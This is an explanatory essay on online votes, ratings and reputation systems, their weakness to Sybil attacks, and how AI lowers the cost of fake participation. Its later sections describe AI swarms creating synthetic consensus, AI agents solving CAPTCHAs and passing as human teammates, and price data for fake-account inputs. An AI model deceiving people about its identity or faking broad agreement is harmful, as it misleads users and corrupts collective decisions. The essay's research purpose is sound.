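# Online consensus systems without physical costs, and how AI can subvert them

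## What is an online consensus system, and what does it mean to anchor one physically?

An online consensus system is any online procedure that combines the acts of many participants into one collective signal or decision. Examples include the upvote total on a forum post, the star rating of a toaster, the running count on a petition, and a ballot in which holders of a digital currency decide how to spend a common fund. "Consensus" is used loosely here, because participants don't have to agree as long as people take the output for the view of a group. The definition also covers what computer scientists call consensus protocols, which keep a network of machines in agreement on a shared record.

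Three rules describe any online consensus system. An entry rule determines who may take part. A contribution rule determines what each participant may submit, such as one vote per item or a score from one to five. A combining rule turns the contributions into a result by adding them, averaging them or using a more complex method.

Prost (2026) compares several working systems in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, limits how many votes an account may cast, deducts a point of the voter's reputation for each downvote on an answer, and adds up the votes. Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts on the social network X, combines users' ratings with a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. On Steemit, a social network that keeps its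 records on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), votes count for more when the voter has committed more currency, so anyone can buy influence.

### What each system counts

The most useful way to sort these systems is by the unit they count, because that unit determines what a cheat has to multiply.

| Unit | Examples | What one actor gains by adding identities |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Likes, star ratings, open polls | One more full vote per account |
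| Reputation | Scores that members earn from other members' ratings | Little at first; more if the new accounts can raise one another's scores |
| Tokens | Steemit votes, ballots of currency holders | Nothing directly: 100 tokens weigh the same in one account or in ten |
| Computation | Bitcoin, a digital currency whose ledger computers compete to extend | Nothing directly: weight follows computing power |
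| Verified persons | Credentials from an in-person roll call or an iris scan | Nothing, unless the actor beats the check or obtains other people's credentials |

Most of the verdicts people see online belong in the top row. Reputation has much of the same weakness, though it looks sturdier, because it consists of ratings that accounts give one another. Some designs address this by including a few members whom the designers trust in advance. EigenTrust, an algorithm that scores members of a peer-to-peer network by their ratings of one another, uses such members to break up malicious groups that rate each other highly.

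The right-hand column is a rough measure of Sybil resistance, the degree to which a system limits what an actor gains by adding identities. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) states the ideal for blockchains, which is that a participant's control should not depend on how many identities they use. The paper also proves that machines in a fully open network cannot solve the basic problem of reaching agreement unless the protocol ties what each machine may do to how much it holds of some scarce resource. A like counter works without such a resource, even when half the likes are forged, but the forgeries change what the number means.

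Moltbook is a social network for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf). According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could establish only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Owning many agents is not in itself an attack, but the number of agents expressing a view there is a very poor guide to how many people hold it.

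### A show of hands and an upvote counter

When forty people in a room vote by a show of hands, each person gets only one vote, even though nobody checks papers or has designed an entry rule. A person can't be in two places at once, and the neighbours would notice anyone who raised both hands.

An upvote counter counts accounts, and the people behind them never have to gather in one place. Each account is a row in a database, created when somebody fills in a form, so one person who fills in the form forty times looks like forty people in the total.

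Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, proposes bringing the advantage of meeting in a room to the internet through what he calls a pseudonym party. People gather in an enclosed space, and the organisers close the entrances at a deadline. The attendees then leave one at a time, each showing a code for an organiser to scan. Each code becomes an anonymous digital token that lasts until the next event. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who attended or has seen the video can compare its length with the size of the crowd. No one has to give a name. The scheme relies entirely on each person having one body, which can be in only one place at a time. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of such schemes, notes that people in remote places may be unable to attend.

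### Physical anchoring

Physical anchoring means tying a participant's weight to something scarce outside software, such as energy, hardware, a human body or presence in a place. The pseudonym party ties weight to bodies. Proof of work gives weight in proportion to computation performed, which ties it to machines and electricity.

A fee of one dollar per account makes accounts scarce but doesn't anchor them physically, because a dollar in a bank is itself an entry in a database. Proof of stake, which gives participants weight in proportion to the digital currency they lock up as a deposit, also lacks a physical anchor. Ford observes that these participants use up no energy or other physical resource and only forgo other uses of the currency while it is locked up. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden draw a related distinction between "on-chain" resources such as stake, whose distribution is public and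 depends on what the ledger records, and "external" ones such as computing power, which the protocol cannot observe directly. This differs slightly from the distinction between physical and non-physical resources, since a bank balance is external to a blockchain but not physical.

Anyone with money can buy chips and power, so Ford groups proof of work and proof of stake together as "proof of investment" and describes both as closer to "one dollar, one vote" than to "one person, one vote". A physical anchor therefore does not guarantee equality, and it matters a great deal whether one actor can accumulate the resource that anchors the system.

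*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) defines C(s, T) as the least an attacker must spend to maintain the influence of s independent participants over T successive rounds. Suppose the resource behind influence is divisible, its influence adds up, it survives use, and its owner can move it freely between identities. Mining hardware and capital both fit this description. The attacker can then buy a stock once and use it in every later round, so the cost grows more slowly than s × T as both numbers rise. If instead every unit of influence needs its own channel, nobody can transfer the channel's output, and unused capacity expires at the end of the round, the cost grows at least in proportion to s × T. In the paper's illustrative formula, with a unit cost of one, the influence of 1,000 participants over 1,000 rounds costs 3,000 units in the reusable case and 1,000,000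 in the other.

In theory, a person taking part in real time is an expensive channel. Chips are physical too, but they count as capital, which is cheap. Maleki and colleagues treat the electricity that chips burn separately, as a recurring cost. The bound for people also depends on conditions outside the mathematics. People sell credentials and outsource their participation, and automation imitates human responses. The paper leaves open how quickly the guarantee decays when this happens. AI agents have no body to verify, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that proofs of personhood do not transfer to software that anyone can copy at almost no cost.

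A digital signature reliably shows that the signer controls a particular secret key, but it doesn't show how many other keys the same person controls. Generating another key takes almost no time or money, so one person can cast every vote in a system even if each vote has a valid signature.

Having friends vouch for keys doesn't help much either. Ford's example is the "web of trust" of the encryption program PGP, in which users sign one another's keys. If Bob signs Charlie's key, Alice learns that Bob associates that key with the name Charlie, but not that Charlie has no second key under the name Dave. Ford's general point is that acquaintances can attest to what they have seen. They can confirm that someone plays the piano, but not that someone has no other identity, because a person can hide one just by keeping quiet.

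### The Sybil attack

A Sybil attack is one actor posing as many participants to gain more weight than the system is designed to give one actor. On social platforms, it usually takes the form of sock puppets, accounts that pose as independent people while someone else controls them. Keeping two accounts is not in itself an attack. Ford defends alter egos as an ordinary part of privacy and objects only when each gets a vote.

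The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Brian Zill suggested the name, after the 1973 book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The paper is about peer-to-peer storage and computing systems, which protect a file by keeping copies on several machines. This protection fails if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur noted that most earlier research on electronic identity had focused on making identities persistent and unforgeable, with much less attention to whether two identities belonged to different parties.

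He claims that without a "logically central, trusted authority" to vouch that each identity corresponds to one entity, an unfamiliar entity can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that a large distributed system cannot meet in practice.

Without an authority, the only direct way to check that two strangers are different people is to set a task that one of them could not do for both, such as storing a large amount of random data or solving a computational puzzle within a time limit.

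- An attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass fifty such tests, and so hold fifty identities.
- If the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker takes them one after another with the same equipment, and the number of identities has no limit.
- Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers opens another door. If ten vouchers suffice, an attacker who gets ten identities in can admit any number more.
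- Even a weak attacker profits when honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100.

Under that last attack, a system designed to tolerate a third of its identities being false could tolerate only one hostile participant in every 300 real ones. Preventing these attacks would therefore require that everyone have nearly equal resources, that all members test all identities at the same time, and that each identity need more vouchers than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur thought none of these conditions was realistic at scale.

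Douceur's paper does not show that having an authority is enough. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for the authority to ensure that each entity has only one identity, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process. A system can also depend on an authority without saying so. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage system that named each machine partly by its internet address and so relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. A change in how addresses work could remove the protection without any change to the storage system. In *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address on similar grounds, since anyone able to obtain many addresses could subvert the majority. Bitcoin counts computing power instead.

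Unlike the networks Douceur studied, commercial platforms have a central authority, the company itself. His result therefore doesn't rule out a shop or a social network vouching for its users. But the company has to check them, and the usual substitutes for checking are weak. As Ford stresses, an attacker can buy phone numbers, internet addresses and credit card numbers in quantity.

### Routes to a false result

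An attacker can defeat the entry rule by adding false participants. This is a Sybil attack in the strict sense, and it works best against systems that count accounts.

An attacker can also exploit the combining rule, even when every account belongs to a different real person. Prost's catalogue of attacks includes groups of members who inflate one another's scores, such as citation cartels among scientists, and members who build a good reputation honestly in order to exploit it later. Forged accounts and exploitation of the combining rule also work well together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates a Sybil attack with an agent that uses three of its identities to report good dealings with a fourth, which raises the fourth's reputation under the scoring rule.

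The remaining way to change the result is to change what real participants believe. This can work even when the entry rule holds, everyone votes once, and the arithmetic is right. Ordinary persuasion, honest or not, does this all the time, and voters' ability to change their minds is not a defect in a voting system. Whether a collective verdict is genuine therefore depends mainly on whether someone forged participation or exploited the rules. Persuasion matters to that question when false participants cause it.

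Fake accounts can influence real users' votes through social proof, the tendency to take other people's apparent agreement as evidence. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes AI swarms, which are sets of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities, coordinate towards one aim and adapt to responses. By posting and liking, a swarm could create a synthetic consensus, in which one operator makes it appear that many independent people agree. Real users who believe the majority is real may then join it. Deleting the fake accounts afterwards would not remove those users' votes, which would pass any authenticity test a platform could run.

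Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the best-known precedent, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, is a reason for caution. People ran the operation by hand, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove.

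## Why can free accounts defeat votes and reputation scores?

Suppose 1,000 people vote in an online poll, 600 for option A and 400 for option B. One supporter of B then registers 201 extra accounts and votes for B with each, so B wins 601 to 600. If an account costs ten cents, the 201 accounts cost $20.10. High turnout alone doesn't help, because the number of extra accounts needed depends only on the margin. A poll that stands at 50,100 to 49,900 can also be reversed with 201 accounts.

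Free accounts can distort star ratings too. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that one person can push an average or a median to practically any value by rating often enough. If a product has 100 honest ratings of two stars, adding 200 false five-star ratings raises the average to four. Adding just 101 raises the median to five, even though the median is known for resisting manipulation because a few extreme values can't move it.

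People still hold votes that free accounts can defeat. Conitzer and Yokoo give the example of the "New Seven Wonders of the World" election, in which anyone with an email address could vote online. The organisers also sold extra votes, although registering another email address was a much cheaper way to get one.

One possible defense is a better rule for combining votes. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, looks for rules that produce good outcomes even when participants act strategically. Researchers in that field call a voting rule false-name-proof if no one ever gains by voting under extra names. Such a rule removes the incentive to create false accounts without having to detect them.

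### How little a vote can decide when accounts are free

Tossing a coin and ignoring the votes is false-name-proof, since there is no reason to vote even once. For two options, Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule that does slightly better. If every vote is for the same option, that option wins. Otherwise a fair coin decides. Consider a voter who prefers A:

- If nobody else votes for B, one vote for A is enough to win.
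- If others have voted for both options, the coin decides whatever this voter does.
- If others have voted only for B, one vote for A forces the coin toss, and further votes for A add nothing.

Extra accounts never help, but the cost is enormous. If 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time.

No rule that treats the two options alike can do better. Under a condition called participation, voters never do worse by voting than by staying home, so an extra vote for A can't lower A's chances. If the rule is also false-name-proof, a second vote for A can't raise them either, because the first voter might have cast it from another account. A's chances are therefore the same with one vote as with 600, and likewise for B. The rule must then handle a result of 600 to 400 like a result of one to one, which it can only settle with a fair coin if it treats A and B alike.

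Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved the result for any number of options. He calls a rule anonymity-proof if it is false-name-proof and satisfies participation, and neutral if it treats all options alike. A rule has both properties exactly when it works as follows. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every vote ranks higher, or flips a fair coin between them if the votes disagree.

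Even if every voter in a ten-option poll puts the same option first, that option can win only if the random draw includes it, so it wins at most 20 per cent of the time. If, for every pair of options, at least one voter disagrees with the rest, as would happen in almost any large poll, then every option has the same chance of winning and the votes have no influence.

Conitzer's rules use chance. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) study rules that don't, and require only that people can't gain by repeating their own vote. They show that no such rule can combine even this weaker false-name-proofness with participation and neutrality when voters may rank the options in any order.

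Bonifacio and Fioravanti's proof begins with a voter who casts a duplicate vote. False-name-proofness implies that the duplicate can't make this voter better off. Participation implies that it can't make them worse off, because the duplicate could be the only vote of a second person with the same preferences. So a duplicate never changes the winner. Replacing voters with duplicates one at a time then shows that the names on the ballots can't matter. Neutrality then fails on ties. If one voter prefers A and another prefers B, swapping their ballots can't change the winner, because names don't matter. But the swap has the same effect as swapping the labels A and B, so a neutral rule would have to change the winner.

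A voting rule can avoid the coin flip if it gives up neutrality, the equal treatment of all options. "Keep the current policy unless every vote is for change" is false-name-proof, but it lets any single voter block change. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó on votes that choose a set of items from a list. If voters judge each item separately, a false-name-proof rule must include an item either with a single vote or only with all of them, so a threshold such as half the votes is not false-name-proof.

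### What changes when an extra vote has a price

Accounts are rarely completely free, since registering one takes some effort. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, include this cost in a model where each voter gains 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses. The first vote is free, and each further vote costs c. If winning is worth 1,000 dollars to someone and an account costs ten cents, c is 1/10,000.

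To deter false votes, a rule must ensure that each one raises an option's chance of winning by no more than c, because otherwise the vote would be worth more than it costs. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the rule most responsive to votes under this limit has two parts. If both options have votes, the leader wins with probability 1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. If only one option has votes, it wins outright.

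With c at 1/100, a lead of 50 votes guarantees victory. The attacker in the opening example would have no reason to act, since 201 accounts would cost twice what winning is worth. Wagman and Conitzer also show that if each voter independently prefers A with some fixed probability, the probability that the rule picks the true majority winner approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), and such close results are rare in a large electorate.

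This is far better than the result for free accounts, but it assumes that each attacker acts alone. With c at 0.15 and two voters on each side, both of A's supporters can agree to cast one extra vote each. A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each of them gains 0.3 for a cost of 0.15. A rule that also deters such agreements has to be much less responsive to the vote count. In the rule Wagman and Conitzer derive, A's chance depends roughly on the ratio between the two sides' votes, so a bigger electorate no longer makes the right result more likely. If c is 1/100 and A's true support is anywhere between a third and two thirds, the rule picks the wrong winner at least 49 per cent of the time in very large electorates.

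Applying both formulas to the poll of 600 against 400 gives these chances that A wins:

| Cost of an extra vote, as a share of what winning is worth | If attackers act alone | If supporters can share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 1/10,000 | 52% | 50.004% |
| 1/1,000 | 70% | 50.04% |
| 1/100 | 100% | 50.4% |

The first column shows why a poll can be safe for one purpose and unsafe for another. If an account costs ten cents, c is 1/100 when ten dollars are at stake and 1/10,000 when a thousand are. Designers also can't tune the rule to a typical voter, because the guarantee holds only if c is a lower bound for everyone, including whoever cares most about the result.

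A site can check identities instead of charging for them, and Conitzer and Yokoo describe a way to check only some. In the honest poll, the site asks 401 of A's 600 voters to prove who they are. If they all do, A has more verified voters than B has votes in total, and the site can declare A the winner. In the attacked poll, where B leads by 601 to 600, the site has to check all 601 of B's accounts. The attacker can verify only one account, so the site deletes the other 201 and starts again with A in the lead. This works only as long as nobody can pass the check with another person's identity documents.

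### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

A reputation score earned over years is harder to get than an account, but a bad reputation does not deter someone who can abandon the name attached to it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts a newspaper report about a woman who told false stories of illness and abuse in an eating-disorder chat group. When its members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banned her, she joined another.

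They model the problem as a game. In each round, players are paired at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two cheaters earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fixed fraction of players, α, leaves for good and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see an identifier's past actions, but not who is behind it.

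If players can't change identifiers, cooperation is easy to sustain: everyone cheats those who misbehaved in the previous round and cooperates with everyone else. If new identifiers are free, a player can cheat, take the extra point and return as a newcomer with a clean record. This is worthwhile unless being a newcomer is noticeably worse than being a veteran. In the solution Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", veterans in good standing cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. Veterans do this just often enough to make cheating and renaming a losing strategy.

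The average payoff per round then falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), it is about 0.95. The loss is small, but all of it comes from mistreating newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better when the population is large, fewer than three in ten players leave each round and people occasionally make mistakes. In any stable arrangement, veterans must expect to do better than newcomers, by enough to deter players from cheating and starting afresh. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to take from newcomers, since part of what newcomers lose goes to other players. The proof needs the condition about mistakes because without mistakes, players could deter all cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating forever as soon as anybody cheats. In a large population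 with mistakes, somebody would soon cheat by accident and end cooperation for everyone.

An entry fee serves the same purpose as dues, and it wastes nothing if all players are alike. It fails when some players are much richer than others. Suppose a point is worth one dollar to a poor player and 100 dollars to a rich one, who cares less about each dollar. Cheating gains one point, so a fee must be about 100 dollars to deter the rich. If a tenth of players leave each round, a player stays for ten rounds on average and earns at most about ten points by cooperating. Those points are worth at most about ten dollars to a poor player, who won't pay 100 dollars to join.

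Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each applicant and certifies one pseudonym per person for a given community, using a digital signature that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. People who use such a pseudonym have in effect promised not to start again under another, so others can safely trust them from the first day. The intermediary is the kind of authority Douceur thought necessary.

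Dues also help against an attacker who wants many accounts at once, because each account has to pay them separately. But dues fail if the attacker's accounts can give each other good standing.

### Scores that depend only on the shape of the network

Many reputation systems compute scores from a network of endorsements, in which an arrow from Ann to Cara means that Ann vouches for Cara. A reputation function is symmetric if a member's score depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on who the members are. Counting endorsements is symmetric, and so is the standard form of PageRank, which ranks web pages by how often someone clicking links at random would land on each. An asymmetric function starts from one or more particular members and measures everyone else's standing from there.

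*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves, in Prost's summary, that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, while some asymmetric ones are. A network of four people shows why. Ann, Ben and Dan vouch for Cara, Cara vouches for Ann, and nobody vouches for Dan.

Dan registers four accounts, Ann2, Ben2, Cara2 and Dan2, and makes them vouch for one another in the same pattern as the originals. The network now has two identical halves. If every member swapped names with their double, the pattern of endorsements would be unchanged, so a symmetric function must give Cara2 the same score as Cara. Dan, who had no endorsements, now controls an account that ties for first place. The same trick defeats every symmetric function. To copy a network of a million members, Dan would need a million accounts, but he wouldn't have to pay for them if accounts are free.

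Now suppose Ann computes the scores from her own position. She treats each arrow as a pipe that can carry one unit of trust, and a member's score is the most trust that can flow from her to that member. Cara scores 1, and the copies score 0 because no pipe leads to them from the original four members.

Suppose Dan does Cara a real favour and she vouches for him. Trust can then flow from Ann through Cara to Dan, and he scores 1. He can attach as many false accounts to himself as he likes, arranged in any pattern, but any trust that reaches them must pass through the pipe from Cara to Dan, so none of them can score more than 1. Dan can't open another pipe without winning over another honest member.

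This scoring method, called maximum flow, still has a weakness, which Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out. Cheng and Friedman's definitions compare accounts one at a time. They require that no false account score higher than the attacker could alone, or overtake someone who ranked above the attacker. They set no limit on the total. If Dan attaches 99 accounts, each of the 100 he controls can score 1, and a site that gives every account a vote weighted by its score would give him 100 votes. (A site can avoid this by computing a single flow to all voters together, which caps Dan's group at one.)

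Stannat and colleagues propose comparing the combined score of all the attacker's accounts with the score the attacker would have if the accounts were merged into one. A system resists the worst attacks if the ratio of the two stays finite however many accounts the attacker adds. The attacker may still gain something from extra accounts, but must contribute unlimited work to take unlimited work from the network. This standard is stricter than Cheng and Friedman's, and maximum flow fails it because Dan's combined score grows with every account he adds.

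Asymmetry alone doesn't make a score Sybil-proof either. Personalised PageRank is asymmetric because its random clicker keeps returning to one chosen member. Stannat and colleagues note that an attacker can still benefit by creating one false account and adding very heavily weighted links in both directions between it and their own, since a clicker who reaches either account then tends to stay there. Prost lists EigenTrust, the algorithm with members trusted in advance, as not Sybil-proof for all its trusted members.

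Starting from particular members also has a drawback for users, because either every viewer sees a different ranking or the operator chooses the starting members for everyone and becomes the authority that open networks were meant to avoid.

### Rules that reward many small contributions

Some voting and funding schemes give extra weight to broad support, which makes them especially vulnerable to anyone who can fake it. In quadratic voting, each participant has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on one issue costs v² credits. People can buy more votes on the issues they care most about, but the rising price makes it hard for one person to dominate. With 100 credits, one identity can buy 10 votes on an issue. The same credits split evenly among four identities buy 20 votes, and split among 100 identities they buy 100.

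If the system gives every new account its own 100 credits, an attacker can increase their budget by opening accounts, rather than only dividing the one they already have. With 100 accounts, they have 10,000 credits and can buy 1,000 votes.

Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. A sponsor provides a pool of money to top up what the public gives. To find a project's total, the scheme adds up the square roots of the individual donations and squares the result. The pool covers the difference between that total and the donations. A single donation of 100 dollars has a square root of 10, which squares to 100, so the pool adds nothing. A hundred donations of one dollar have square roots that add up to 100, which squares to 10,000, so the pool adds 9,900 dollars.

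More generally, splitting D dollars evenly over n accounts earns a match of (n − 1) × D dollars. In this example, each account after the first adds 100 dollars to the match, so faking donors is profitable as long as an account costs less than that and the matching pool has money left. Donors who control the project also get their own 100 dollars back.

False donors raise the match even more when a project also has real donors. Fifty real people giving one dollar each draw a match of 2,450 dollars. If the project's owner adds 50 false one-dollar donors, the match rises to 9,900 dollars. The extra 7,450 dollars is about three times what the false donors would draw on their own, so a moderately popular project has more to gain from cheating than an unknown one.

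Quadratic schemes weight a contribution by its square root, so someone can gain influence by splitting money across several accounts. The same is true of any formula in which doubling a contribution less than doubles its weight, because two half-sized contributions then outweigh one whole. To remove the incentive to split, weight must grow at least in proportion to money. Proportional weight means one dollar, one vote, which quadratic schemes were supposed to improve on.

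Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, prove a related result about measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal wealth and 1 when one holder has everything. If people can split their wealth among false names, the only measures that splitting doesn't affect are those that depend on total wealth alone, and these don't show how wealth is divided. Splitting can raise or lower the Gini coefficient. If two people have 10 coins each, the coefficient is 0, but it rises if one of them splits the coins into accounts of 9 and 1. The coefficient of 0.88 that some commentators have cited as proof of extreme inequality among Bitcoin holders was calculated from accounts, so it doesn't show how unequal the owners are.

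### How far the theorems reach

The voting theorems require that a false vote never benefit the person who casts it, whatever everyone else does. A voting rule fails this test if one person would gain in a single situation, however rare. Majority voting fails it, but someone with fifty spare accounts would have little chance of changing the result of a poll that stands at 90,000 to 10,000. Wagman and Conitzer mention a weaker test, in which false votes must not benefit the attacker on average given what the attacker expects others to do, but leave it for later work.

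The theorems also guarantee less than they seem to, because they assume that attackers want a particular option to win and weigh the cost of getting it. They don't cover someone who only wants to spoil the vote. Under the unanimity rule, that person can turn a vote of 1,000 to 0 into a coin toss with a single account. Friedman and Resnick do allow for malicious players, and find that a small fraction of them causes the same trouble as honest mistakes.

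Real systems relax the assumption of free identities more than any other. Platforms charge fees, require phone numbers, delete accounts they suspect and make newcomers wait. Conitzer and Yokoo also report attempts to design a test that a person could easily pass once but not twice, because remembering the first attempt would make the second confusing. When tried on human subjects, the tests were nowhere near reliable enough to use.

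Prost argues that rate limits, another common safeguard, work only if identities cost something. A cap of ten votes a day limits a person with one account, but if accounts are free, that person can open another. Penalties that reduce an account's reputation have the same weakness, because the owner can abandon the account and start a new one.

Charging for accounts protects a vote less than it seems to if an attacker can keep using the accounts. Maleki and colleagues' analysis suggests that the protection depends on whether attackers must pay for influence again in every round. An attacker who spends $20.10 on 201 accounts and uses them in 50 polls before the platform finds them has paid about 40 cents per poll.

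## What does AI change about the cost of fake participation?

An account on some platforms can cost ten cents, but an account alone doesn't make a convincing participant. Somebody has to open it, get it past automated checks, give it a history that looks like a person's, and write or vote with it. People used to do most of this work by hand. AI has made some of it almost free but has barely changed the cost of the rest.

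### Opening the account

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they activate a new account. Vendors get around this by running farms of thousands of SIM cards and selling the codes they receive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms.

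The researchers identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, a script collects prices and stock levels through the interfaces vendors provide for automated customers. The index then averages the prices of a few comparable vendors, giving more weight to those with more codes in stock.

The price of a fake account varies by country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. The 201 accounts that reversed the 600 to 400 poll would cost about $20 at the British average and $991 at the Japanese one. Global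 averages by platform were $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

These prices are for codes, and a code doesn't always produce an account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. At 26 cents a code, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and less than 30 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, but they struggle to tell a physical SIM card in a SIM farm from an ordinary customer's.

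AI does little to lower these prices because the market depends on hardware. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* describes raids in October 2025 in which police seized about 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 SIM cards. Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* reports that, in a separate case that month, police seized about 75,000 cards, which the suspects had allegedly bought from different operators while travelling around Europe.

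The supply of verification codes is limited, but not enough to make them expensive. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, which the Cambridge researchers think reflects demand from influence operations. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pose as a user in another. A 15 per cent rise adds only 15 cents to a one-dollar code, which won't stop an operation with a budget.

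### Passing automated checks

CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to tell people from machines, such as picking out every picture that contains a bus. Attackers were paying people to solve them long before AI could. *ProCAPTCHA* puts the price as low as $1 to $3 per 1,000 puzzles. CAPTCHAs therefore never added much to the cost of a fake account, and AI can't save an attacker much by solving them.

AI has become much better at solving CAPTCHAs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3 per cent of puzzles and every AI agent fell far short. In *Robot Visions* (2026), Sivakorn and Gottlieb report that free models passed 463 of 500 live sessions (92.6 per cent) of Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service. They blame most of the failures on reCAPTCHA's risk score, because the service kept giving new puzzles to sessions it rated as suspicious. That score draws on signs such as browsing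 history, so the more durable part of the check measures reputation.

AI agents still struggle with harder puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle. The best agent solved 90 per cent on clean pages, 79 per cent on cluttered pages and 62 per cent of a harder set. When the test also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle, the best score was 45 per cent. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 378 puzzles. They handled recognition well but struggled with exact positions and counting. Adding those demands to one easy puzzle cut the success rate of leading models from over 95 per cent to zero.

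Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies, so the results are better evidence of which designs are harder than of how long they will stay hard. Even a perfect redesign would only restore the situation before AI, because an attacker can pay someone to solve any puzzle that ordinary users can solve.

### Keeping up a believable history

An attacker can buy an account with a history or build up the history of a new one. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace for a combined $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. It warns that sellers inflate some of these prices, and 16 listings asked for more than $1 million. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Even that is thousands of times the price of a code for a new account, although much of it pays for the followers who come with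 the account.

Building histories for fake accounts used to mean paying someone to post under many names for months and remember what each character had said. An AI agent can do this for the cost of generating the text, but it can't shorten the wait when a system requires accounts to be a certain age. Community Notes accepts ratings only from accounts that are at least six months old and have a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates that such a number costs $3 a month in the United States, and that phone numbers make up most of the cost of manipulating the system.

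Friedman and Resnick's "dues" worked because a newcomer had to put up with bad treatment before earning trust. An operator with a hundred AI-run accounts can put them all through that period at once while doing something else.

### Writing and acting

Of the costs of fake participation, AI has cut the cost of writing the most. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites a report that workers at Russian troll farms earned $660 a month for writing 100 comments a day, or about 22 cents a comment. A complete AI debate, which the paper treats as equal to three comments, cost less than half a cent at early 2025 prices. That is about 0.15 cents a comment, or roughly 147 times cheaper. The AI figure covers only the charge for using the model, not the labor of setting up the system.

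Fake clicks were already so cheap that AI could save little on them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index quotes prices from 2022 and 2023, when €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so a comment cost fifty times as much as a like. AI therefore lowers the cost of fake upvotes and star ratings much less than that of fake reviews, arguments and public comments, which have to read like a person's own view.

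### Can people recognise AI-run accounts?

AI-generated text is useful to an operator only if readers think a person wrote it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in three-member online teams that worked on a creative, ethical or analytical task. Afterwards, 786 participants made 1,572 judgments about whether their teammates were human or AI. They labelled 32 per cent of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28 per cent of the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

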